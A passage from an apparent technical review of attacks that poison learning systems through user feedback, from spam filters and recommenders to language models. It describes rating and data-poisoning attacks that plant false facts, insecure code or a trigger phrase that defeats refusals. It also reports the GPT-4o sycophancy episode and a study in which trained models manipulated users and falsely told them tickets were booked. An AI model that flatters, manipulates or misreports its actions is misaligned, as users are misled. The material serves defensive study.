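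Velox tests its model on a pool of songs chosen partly to learn about them. This reduces the model's influence on its own test, but the accounts rating the songs can still be fake.

On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on AI models, a false vote can raise the rank of a model that wasn't part of the comparison. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a score for each model to all the votes together, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. If model A ranks just above model T, a vote for some third model over A lowers A's score and may let T pass it.

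Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging with about 1.7 million past votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. Any one model appears in only about 1% of contests, so an attacker who rigs only those contests may need more than 10,000 votes to raise the model by one place. An attacker who identified the anonymous models from their answers and rigged every contest could improve a model's rank with hundreds of votes. Chatbot Arena said it knew of no actual attempt, in a statement included in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). A company that chooses between versions of its own recommender by counting users' reactions would have a similar weakness.

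False feedback can affect an alarm almost at once, while a contaminated test set does harm when models are next compared. The operator can detect both more easily by calculating errors separately for long-standing, well-verified accounts and for everyone else. Keeping one set of test examples that live feedback can't enter also helps.

### Messages that train the recipient's filter

An attacker who can send something to a person may not need to give any feedback. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this on the SpamBayes spam filter in 2008. Their attacker sends messages that really are spam, the recipients' system correctly labels them as spam, and training on those labels damages the filter.

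SpamBayes gives each word a spam score based on how often it appears in spam and in good mail:

score(w) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word w, and b is the fraction of good messages that contain it. The filter shrinks this score towards a preset value when few messages contain the word. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, messages up to 0.15 count as good, messages above 0.9 count as spam, and those in between are "unsure".

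Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 good messages and 5,000 spam messages. A client's surname appears in five good messages and no spam, so its score is 0, ignoring the shrinkage. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the name. It now appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of good mail, and its score rises to 0.95. The same attack on a common word that appears in 20% of good mail and 5% of spam raises its score only from 0.20 to 0.26. An attacker can most easily raise the scores of rare words, which are often the filter's evidence that a message concerns the recipient's own business.

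The dictionary attack tries to do this to as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues tested one version with the 98,568 words of an English dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They used a training set of 10,000 real messages, half of them spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of good mail. It did more damage than the English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. Its size also made it easy to spot. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

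The focused attack needs far fewer words because the attacker wants to block only one message that they expect the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants to hide a competitor's bid might send spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues simulated different levels of knowledge by varying the probability that the attacker correctly guessed each word of the expected message. They used an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen targets.

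With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the attack succeeded 32% of the time. Guessing only some of the words works because their spam scores rise much more than the scores of the other words fall.

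The focused attack is more worrying for a reviewer than the dictionary attack. The dictionary attack makes the filter fail on ordinary mail, so users complain. Testing each message's effect before training on it also caught every dictionary attack message, but it couldn't distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because their effect appears only when the targeted message arrives.

In 2008, some filters, such as SpamAssassin, already used a learner of this kind as only one of several tests. Large providers now also rely heavily on who sent a message, and since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail. A provider today would probably reject messages stuffed with 90,000 words, so the 36% figure is weak evidence of how current filters would perform. The focused attack's messages can be short, though, and its mechanism could still work wherever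 a filter learns words or topics from mail that strangers can send.

A web page can also send feedback in the victim's name. Xing and colleagues showed in 2013 that a page could make a visitor's browser tell YouTube that the visitor had watched certain videos. They chose videos linked by co-visitation to the ones they wanted to promote, and tested the attack on new accounts using 100 popular channels. In every case, the promoted videos filled both personalised places in the suggestions beside each of 114 videos. New accounts are the easiest to attack because they have no other viewing history to influence the suggestions. To promote an unknown video, an attacker could first use a few dozen views to link it to another video, then plant that other video in victims' histories.

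These attacks can take effect at the victim's next request, or at the next retraining if the filter learns in batches. The victim may notice unfamiliar entries in a viewing history but will rarely notice a missing email. The operator can look for words or senders whose scores changed sharply after a few similar messages, and for recorded views that began on another company's website.

### Hijacked accounts

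Someone who takes over an account can give feedback as its owner. Elmas and colleagues found over 108,000 accounts that had taken part in the attacks on Turkish trends. Of the 1,031 still-active accounts they examined, 486 seemed to belong to real people who wrote original posts and held conversations. The researchers suspected that attackers had hijacked most of these 486. Some owners had given their login details to schemes that promised free followers.

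The owners kept using their accounts while the attackers posted from them. Elmas and colleagues contacted 13 owners, who either hadn't known about the posts or thought the problem too small to deal with. The quick deletions hid most of the activity from both the owners and Twitter.

A hijacked account is useful to an attacker because its age and honest history help it pass checks for fake accounts. In a system like Velox, a long history also makes the owner's weights harder to change, so their recommendations may shift only slowly. That history doesn't protect the parts of the system that users share, so a click from the hijacked account can count as much towards a new ad's weights as any other click. An attacker can therefore affect other users before the owner notices anything wrong.

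False feedback can begin to affect shared item weights within minutes. Signs that an account has been taken over include two incompatible patterns of behaviour. Among 104 accounts that publicly used an opposition candidate's slogan, 43 had also posted and deleted a slogan praising the president. Location tags can also help reveal a takeover. The tags on some of the accounts' posts implied that they had travelled an average of 24,582 kilometres in a week. Changing the password stops new false feedback, but the attacker's earlier activity stays in the owner's history and the training log until somebody removes it.

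### Checking a real system

A reviewer can measure many of these delays by having test accounts give harmless feedback on a test item, then timing how long an unconnected account's results take to change. The table gives the answers for Velox. In the last column, the reviewer can record whether each path exists in the system under review, how long it takes, and who would see the warning sign.

| Path | How fast it acts | What would reveal it | In Velox | System under review |
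|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | When the service recomputes them | Mean of users' weights moves away from the median | Open: new users get the average of all users' weights | |
| Item or advertiser weights | Minutes | Bursts of feedback, quick deletions, new and old accounts disagreeing | Closed: song features change only at retraining | |
| Feedback log | At the next retraining | Old and new models rank items differently for the same users | Open: the system stores every rating | |
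| Monitors and test data | Almost at once for alarms, at the next comparison for tests | Errors differ between verified accounts and others | Open: high errors trigger retraining | |
| Content sent to a victim | At the victim's next request or the next retraining | A few words, senders or items gain sharply after similar messages | Depends on who can add songs | |
| Hijacked account | Minutes where items have fast weights | Two patterns of behaviour in one account | Open: ratings count as the owner's | |

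## How large attacks are, in the field and in experiments

The risk these paths pose to an operator depends on how many accounts an attacker needs and what the attacker can achieve with them. Large providers see the most attacks but publish few figures, and the best-documented cases are old and come from webmail. Experiments and theorems give more exact numbers, but only for simplified systems.

### Accounts that vote "not spam"

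In June 2010 Microsoft sued a group of people and companies over false feedback on Hotmail, its webmail service. Microsoft alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). It also accused them of joining two of its programmes for legitimate senders under false pretences, to get detailed data about their own mailings (Claburn, 2010, *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*). If so, they could send spam, mark it as legitimate and then check whether this had worked.

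Microsoft's complaint also alleged that one defendant sold verified Hotmail accounts from $15 per thousand. It cited a website that offered to solve the puzzles that keep bots from signing up, from $2 per thousand. In the earlier illustration of a service with a million users, 10,000 false accounts supplied a third of every new listener's starting value. At the 2010 price, those accounts would cost $150. If a click takes no more work than a puzzle, a million votes would add about $2,000.

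These were one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and they describe what the defendants did but don't measure how much extra spam got through. The main defendant, Boris Mizhen, had already paid Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier spam case. Virus Bulletin (2010) reported that this time one of his associates argued that the messages couldn't be spam because so many users had moved them out of their junk folders. The false votes could therefore help the sender argue with the provider as well as get past the filter.

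A year later, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) measured the practice, which they named vote gaming, using four months of votes from a large webmail provider. In their model, a spammer uses bots to control many hijacked accounts, sends messages to those accounts, and has them vote "not spam". The filter then mislabels the messages as legitimate, and the computers that sent them can keep sending for longer.

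Existing detection methods clustered accounts to find those that bots used to send spam. They missed many accounts that only voted, probably in part because those accounts sent nothing suspicious. Ramachandran and colleagues developed a clustering method for voting accounts and found 1.1 million that attackers might have taken over. They reported a false positive rate of 0.17% and described the method as nearly ten times as effective as the older clustering.

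How much a rate of 0.17% matters depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose it means that the method wrongly flags 0.17% of honest accounts. In the service with a million accounts, 10,000 of them false, it would flag about 1,700 honest users. Even if it caught every false account, one flagged account in seven would belong to an honest user. With only 1,000 false accounts, most flagged accounts would be honest. On this evidence, an operator could reasonably give flagged accounts' votes less weight, but closing the accounts would be harder to justify.

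The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on whether every vote counts equally. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a filter that adds up the trust levels of the people who report a message, ignoring anyone below a threshold. Users gain trust by agreeing with people the system already trusts, at most once per period. In simulations, the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker held most of the provider's accounts, which would mean more than 500,000 for the service with a million users. This result is limited because the study's real reports included none from known attackers, and because an attacker could behave honestly for months to earn trust before using it.

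### Attempts of unknown size

Google has confirmed that spammers attack Gmail in the same way. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein says some of the most advanced spam groups do this regularly, and recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. The post doesn't give the number of accounts involved or the effect on anyone's inbox. Four is a minimum, because a provider can count only the attempts it notices.

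Bursztein also described a 2017 campaign by willing participants, in which a group of users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app by leaving thousands of one-star ratings in Google's and Apple's app stores. The webmail attacks were larger, but an app's average rating pools far less feedback than a mail filter does.

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is a famous case but provides little evidence about the size of attacks. Users soon had it posting racist messages. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. The company blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but didn't explain what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* said only that users had abused Tay's "commenting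 skills".

Some of Tay's tweets repeated what people had written to it, which requires no learning. Others were original, but they might have come from the conversation in progress rather than from a lasting change to the model. Without knowing whether the model changed lastingly, or how many people took part, nobody can use Tay to estimate how much feedback it takes to corrupt a shared component.

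### A simulated feedback loop

In an experiment, researchers can count every false click and run the same system again without the attack. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) uses a simulation to measure how much of what ordinary users see an attacker can take over. Each main run had 200 simulated users, 1,000 items and 30 rounds. In every round, coordinated accounts interacted with some of the 40 items they were promoting. The recommender then updated itself and showed each ordinary user ten items, and the users' simulated reactions fed into the next round.

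The main measure is how much the attack increases the promoted items' share of ordinary users' recommendations, compared with a matching run without the attack. The table gives this increase in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for an attack that made 1,120 false interactions.

| Data | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, personal match and other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
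| News (MIND) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music (LastFM) | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Random ranking ignores feedback, so its zeros show that the promoted items didn't gain simply by being in the catalogue. With at most 60,000 recommendations in total (200 users, 30 rounds, ten items per round), each false interaction produced up to 25 extra recommendations on the music data when the system ranked by popularity, and fewer than two on the news data. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that popularity lasts in music because people return to the same artists, while news goes out of date quickly.

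The training method can matter as much as the data. On the music data, the same attack raised the promoted items' share by 25.9 points in one recommender and 1.5 points in another that was trained with a different objective. Both use matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item by a short list of numbers.

These attacks were large for the size of the service. With 200 users, 1,120 false interactions come to 5.6 per user. At the same rate, an attack on a service with a million users would involve 5.6 million. When Li and colleagues increased the number of users without giving the attacker more interactions, the attack had less effect on the music data. The number of false interactions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the amount of honest activity.

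A separate test used LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. The attacker added fake profiles that connected one film to several popular ones. When fake profiles made up 15% or less of the users, they had essentially no effect on what ordinary users saw. At 20%, the film's share of recommendations rose by at most about 0.2 points, and at 25% it rose by about 3.5 points. If the lists held ten films, as in the main runs, a 3.5-point rise would put the film in roughly a third of them. Fake profiles that didn't link the film to popular ones had almost no effect at any attack size.

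The jump happens because a recommendation list has a cut-off. In a smaller test on the same kind of recommender, adding 5% fake profiles moved the promoted film up by about 1,250 places, but not into any user's top 20. At 10% it had risen by about 1,370 places and reached the top 20 for 5% of users. At 20% it had risen only about 40 places further, but was in the top 20 for 97% of users. The recommender's accuracy on honest users' held-out choices stayed about the same, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the attack, but could have seen the film rising long before users did by tracking the ranks of individual items.

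All these results depend on how the simulated users react, because their reactions affect later lists. Li and colleagues wrote the formula for those reactions themselves. For news, they also tried a formula fitted to real clicks, which raised the attack's effect from 8.5 to 10.2 points. The fitted formula was only slightly better than chance at predicting which articles people would click, and they did no similar check for films or music. The simulation is better evidence of which kinds of ranking are vulnerable than of how large the effect would be on a real service.

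### Fans who each add one song

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) used real playlists to show that a group need not be enormous to change a modern recommender, although the LightGCN result might suggest otherwise. In its hypothetical scenario, fans of a little-known artist agree to each add one new song to a single playlist they already own. The playlists remain pleasant to listen to because so little changes, and every account is genuine.

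The experiment trained a version of the model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist. The training data were 980,000 public Spotify playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success by amplification:

amplification = share of other people's playlists for which the model recommends the song / share of training playlists that the fans changed

An amplification of 1 means that the song gets recommendations in proportion to the fans' numbers. When fans changed 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, the best strategy reached an amplification of 23, and the model recommended the song for about 0.5% of other playlists. In some tests, changing as few as 60 playlists produced an amplification of up to 25, and the song got 40 times as many recommendations as an ordinary song that appeared equally often in the training data.

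The attack's success depended almost entirely on the song's position. With 200 playlists, putting the song at a random position or near the start of every playlist had no effect. The successful strategy put it straight after the rarest song in each playlist. Close to half of the songs in the data appear in only one playlist, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them, and one new example can be enough to get a song past the cut-off.

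Larger groups did better by putting the song just before popular songs, which concentrated their influence on a few common situations. Fans who controlled 2% of playlists achieved an amplification of about 10, so the model recommended their song for roughly a fifth of other playlists. This amplification was lower than the smallest groups achieved, but the total effect was about 40 times as large.

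To find the rarest songs, the fans need to know how common each song is in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested Spotify's public play counts from 2024 as a substitute, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of the playlists still got more than 85% of the amplification it would have got with complete information, and a group with 0.1% got about half.

The changed playlists hardly affected the quality of other recommendations. When more than 3% of playlists were changed, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have wanted. This is good for listeners, but it also makes the changes unlikely to be detected by a general quality check. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that someone who controls many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same method.

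The experiment's fans were a random sample of all playlist owners. Real fans of one artist have similar tastes, so their playlists would cover fewer situations, and the song might reach fewer strangers. The experiment also trained the model only once and had no filter for unusual changes.

The next table scales these results and the earlier *IndirectAD* result to a service with a million users, treating each playlist as one account.

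| Experiment | Share of users or playlists | Accounts in a service with a million users | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and Mendler-Dünner | 0.02% | 200 | Song recommended for about 0.5% of other playlists |
| *IndirectAD* | 0.05% | 500 | Increased exposure of the promoted item |
| Baumann and Mendler-Dünner | 2% | 20,000 | Song recommended for about 20% of other playlists |
| Li and colleagues, LightGCN | 15% | 150,000 | Essentially none |
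| Li and colleagues, LightGCN | 25% | 250,000 | Film's share of recommendations up by about 3.5 points |

The effects were measured in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the largest successful attack used more than 1,000 times as many accounts as the smallest. Much of that difference is probably due to how well each attack suited its target. The fake profiles in the LightGCN test followed one simple pattern, while the fans chose a position for their song in each playlist. An operator who plans only for crude attacks could greatly overestimate how many accounts an attacker needs. At the price alleged in 2010, even 250,000 accounts would cost $3,750, so the larger expense today is probably making them pass as real.

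### Algorithms that learn by trying options

Theorists can prove how much false feedback it takes to gain control of a simpler kind of system, called a *bandit algorithm*. It repeatedly chooses one of several options, such as which headline to show, and learns only from the reaction to the one it chose. It has to try each option often enough to learn how good it is, without choosing bad ones too often. Thompson sampling, which LinkedIn uses for advertisements, is a bandit algorithm.

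Another common method is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives each option the score

average reward + 3σ √(ln t / N)

and chooses the highest. Here t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the algorithm has seen feedback on the option, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for options with little feedback, and it shrinks as N grows.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who sees each choice and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. One test with two options used an algorithm that usually picks the option with the better average reward and occasionally picks at random. Under attack, it chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. In another test, the UCB algorithm under attack chose the worse option in all but two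 of ten million rounds.

The attacker steers the algorithm toward the worse option by lowering the rewards of the better one. After a few bad results the algorithm rarely tries the better option, so the attacker rarely has to act again, and the total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the rewards of the worse option would require a much larger total change, because the attacker would have to do it nearly every time the algorithm chose that option.

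This attack requires enough access to alter real users' reactions. Someone inside the company's data pipeline might have that access, but the owner of a fake account can't change another listener's skip. Jun and colleagues also let the attacker change a reward by any amount, whereas a click can only be present or absent.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, removed both assumptions. Their attacker can only add valid feedback, such as a low rating from a fake account, and can't alter anyone else's. They tested the attack on UCB with ten films, using average ratings from MovieLens, and tried to promote the least popular film. UCB chose that film in 99.68% of a million rounds.

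The bonus in the formula explains how this is possible. In the test σ was 0.5, so a film with 346 pieces of feedback has a bonus of 0.30 at round one million. If its average is more than 0.30 below the promoted film's, its score can't be the highest, and the algorithm stops showing it. Lowering a rival film's average from 0.8 to 0.2 after 346 showings would take 1,038 fake ratings of zero. Doing this to nine such rivals would take about 9,300, or 0.9% of all the feedback. With a billion rounds instead of a million, the attacker would need only one and a half times as many fake ratings.

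The timing of the fake ratings mattered more than their number. When Zeng and colleagues added the same fake ratings at random times, UCB chose the promoted film only 0.02% of the time. By the time most of the fake ratings arrived, the better films had probably collected so many honest ratings that the fake ones made little difference. Splitting the attack into batches of at most ten ratings, with pauses between them, worked as well as adding all the ratings at once, so a filter that detects only large bursts would miss it.

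The attack needs few fake ratings only because the algorithm gets no honest feedback on a film once it stops showing it. A music service can still get feedback on songs it has stopped recommending, because listeners search for songs and play them from their own libraries. Zeng and colleagues point out that if such feedback keeps arriving at a steady rate, the number of fake ratings may have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their model also keeps a single average for each film across all users and doesn't filter feedback. Their analysis also covers Thompson sampling, but not versions that take account of who the user is, such as LinkedIn's.

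### What robust algorithms guarantee

Other theorists have designed bandit algorithms that limit the damage from false feedback. The algorithm in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) runs several learners in parallel. False feedback easily misleads the fast learners, but the slow ones can override their decisions about which options to drop. The slow learners make only a small fraction of the choices, so they receive only a small fraction of the false feedback.

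Lykouris and colleagues measure damage by regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The attacker's effort is C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change made to any option's reward in that round. Their algorithm doesn't need to know C, and its regret grows in proportion to C. They also proved that any algorithm that learns quickly from honest feedback must lose roughly in proportion to C in some cases, so their result is close to the best possible.

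In their guarantee, C multiplies the regret that the algorithm would have had anyway. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found an algorithm for which it only adds to it:

regret ≤ constant × K × C + roughly the regret without an attack

When K, the number of options, is ten and 100 rewards are completely false, the attack adds at most a constant times 1,000 to the regret.

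The algorithm works in periods, each up to about four times as long as the one before. In each period it relies only on feedback from the previous one, so the effect of false feedback gradually fades. It also never drops an option permanently, so a film that false ratings have pushed down still gets a few showings in every period, and honest viewers can restore its score.

With ten options, a million rounds and a 95% guarantee, the published settings make the algorithm try each option about 10,600 times before it starts to favour any of them. This caution takes up more than a tenth of the rounds. Gupta and colleagues chose the settings to make the proof work. An engineer would probably use much smaller values, but the proved guarantee would then no longer apply.

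These guarantees seem to conflict with the attacks that need only small changes to the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) describes an attack that works even on algorithms designed for rewards that an opponent chooses. The attack can force any algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero to pick the attacker's option in nearly every round, with a total change to the rewards that is tiny compared with the number of rounds.

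Both results hold because they assume different attackers. In the robust setting, the attacker must choose how to change the rewards before knowing which option the algorithm will pick. To make a better option look worse, the attacker must lower its reward in nearly every round, including rounds when the algorithm doesn't pick it, so C becomes very large. An attacker who sees the choice first, as in the work of Jun and colleagues, only has to lower the reward in the few rounds when the algorithm tries the better option.

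Fake accounts don't fit either assumption well. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly searches for things that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it. The bot sees which advertisement it got before deciding what to do, which their model rules out, but it can't alter anyone else's clicks. Accounts that can rate any film they like have a further advantage because they can aim all their feedback at the rivals. A service could remove this advantage by learning only from reactions to items it chose to show. But it would also lose the honest feedback from people who searched for an item themselves, and that feedback makes the attack of Zeng and colleagues harder to carry out.

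## When the system that adapts is a language model

Much like a recommender, an AI assistant has a shared component and a per-user component. The shared component is the language model, a neural network with billions of parameters that generates the text. The company changes it in training runs. The per-user component is a set of saved notes, which hold most of what the assistant learns about one person. When that person asks for something, software selects the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input.

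Unlike the per-user weights in Velox, which can only raise or lower a score, a note can contain an instruction, and an assistant that can send email may follow it.

### How often assistants change

Most companies update the shared component by releasing a new model only every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). ChatGPT's GPT-4o model received five major updates in roughly its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

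Cursor, which makes a code editor, is much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions that train the next one. Jain explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive average reward only if programmers accept it more than 25% of the time.

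This rule makes it possible to estimate the effect false feedback could have. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain suggestion 10% of the time, so the model learns to withhold it. Out of 500 honest reactions, 50 are acceptances. Another 100 false acceptances would bring the total to 150 out of 600, which is exactly 25%, and any more would teach the model to show the suggestion to everyone. For a common piece of code, honest reactions would soon outnumber the false ones. For a rarely used software library, the effect of 100 false acceptances might last a long time.

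Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters and tests the model before release. In a comparison on live traffic, users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies to the retrained model.

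The Chinese transport company DiDi has used a language model to plan business trips since June 2025, and its product team checks every updated version before release, according to *DeepTravel* (2025). A hundred training steps take about 30 hours on 32 processors, so updating the model every few hours would be difficult even without this check. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained a model on a fixed collection of real conversations but recommends that a deployed model learn continually from its own conversations.

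The per-user component usually changes sooner. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* reports TIME magazine's findings that Meta's assistant Muse updates each user's profile every hour from chats, messages and emails, and analyses the day's conversations every night. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, also keep context between sessions, as Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI*.

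A few designs train parameters for one person. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes powerNAP, which learns to predict what a person will do next on a computer. It trains continuously or overnight and discards each recorded action after using it once. Discarding the data helps privacy, but if some actions turn out to be false, nobody can retrain the model with those actions left out.

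| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Shared parameters | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Shared parameters | As often as every five hours |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Shared parameters | Five major updates in about a year |
| DiDi's travel planner | Shared parameters | When the product team approves a version |
| Meta's Muse | Each user's profile | Hourly, with a nightly analysis |
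| powerNAP | One person's model and memory | Continuously or overnight |

### Changing the shared model with ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change the answers everyone gets by using an assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These buttons seem to give an attacker little power, because a user can rate an answer but can't write it. The team studied *preference tuning*, a form of batch retraining that makes a model more likely to give answers people rated well.

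The attacker sets up a request that the model might answer with either a true statement or a false one, then gives the false one a thumbs-up whenever it appears. The model has to produce each statement some of the time, because the attacker can't reward a false statement that never appears, and rewarding one that always appears can't make it more likely.

Most of the experiments used a tuning method called KTO, which minimises this loss for each rated answer:

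loss = 1 − σ(f · β · (r − z)),  r = log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term z measures how far the model's answers to that request have moved overall, and the constant β controls how far ratings can move the model. Suppose z is zero and tuning has already made an upvoted answer ten times as likely, so that r is 2.3. The push to raise its probability further is then 99% as strong as it was at the start if β is 0.1, but only a third as strong if β is 1. A high β therefore has a similar effect to strong shrinkage, and it also slows learning from honest ratings.

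Hillel and colleagues tuned Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection. One aim was to make the model answer as if an invented animal were real. They then asked it two-option questions about the animal without any of the attacker's wording. It chose the false option 5% of the time before tuning and 51% after. When the attacker's requests had also included the question that other users would later ask, the figure was 65%.

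Random guessing would choose the false option half the time, so at 51% the model had gone from nearly always right to about chance. Only in the 65% result did it choose the false option clearly more often than the true one. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed at about 60%, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the change.

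Adding honest ratings gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, the untuned model chose the false headline 34% of the time. Tuning it on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them false, raised this to 81%. With 100 false ratings and 10,000 honest ones, the rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while honest ratings of answers on other subjects barely counteract them.

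This appears to conflict with the simulated music service described earlier, where adding users weakened an attack of fixed size. The difference is probably that songs in a popularity ranking compete for the same places, so every honest play counts against the promoted song. With an assistant, a rating of a cake recipe has no bearing on an invented animal. The attacker's ratings should therefore probably be compared with the honest ratings on the same subject, and an obscure subject may have almost none.

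The version presented at ICLR in 2026 also tested open-ended questions, and the planted facts mostly did not appear in the answers. Even with 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000, the model answered as it had before tuning. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With only 200 false ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a security check in 60% of its programs. It could already write code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make leaving it out more likely. This makes the code result more worrying than the invented animal, and programmers would often have trouble spotting the missing check.

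The experiments only partly resemble a real attack, because the researchers assembled the ratings themselves, used small open models and didn't test the filters a company might apply. They did check whether models would produce the false statements on request, and GPT-5 did so in 43% of trials. With DPO, another common tuning method, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. This looks considerably weaker than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

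Later training can hide planted behaviour without removing it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can alter training data directly, which gives them more power than an ordinary user has. Early in training, these attackers altered some of the examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply whenever a request contained a certain phrase. Preference tuning on clean data then reduced the attack's success to near zero.

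The planted behaviour could still return. In a small model, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples at the first stage and at most 1% of the preference data at the second made the attack succeed almost every time. Without the first stage, the attacker had to corrupt 2% of the preference data. With a different tuning method, the attack failed when only one stage was corrupted but worked when both were. A model trained on a corrupted batch of ratings can therefore pass a company's tests and still be easier to attack through a later batch.

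### When honest ratings make a model worse

Ratings can damage a model even without an attacker. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. Stored memories also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly.

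OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was poorly suited to revealing it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

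By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something had gone wrong with GPT‑4o. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A check for fake or coordinated accounts wouldn't have helped, because the ratings were sincere. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

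Experiments from 2024 suggest that this kind of harm can be much harder to see. Researchers trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on conversations with users simulated by other language models. In each round, they gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth. The models became manipulative. One simulated therapist encouraged drug use, and a booking assistant whose tool always failed told people their tickets were booked.

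When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the trained model still gave harmful answers to those users and normal answers to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly showed little change. A trial that averages all users' ratings would probably miss the harm too, because the affected users are few and give high ratings.

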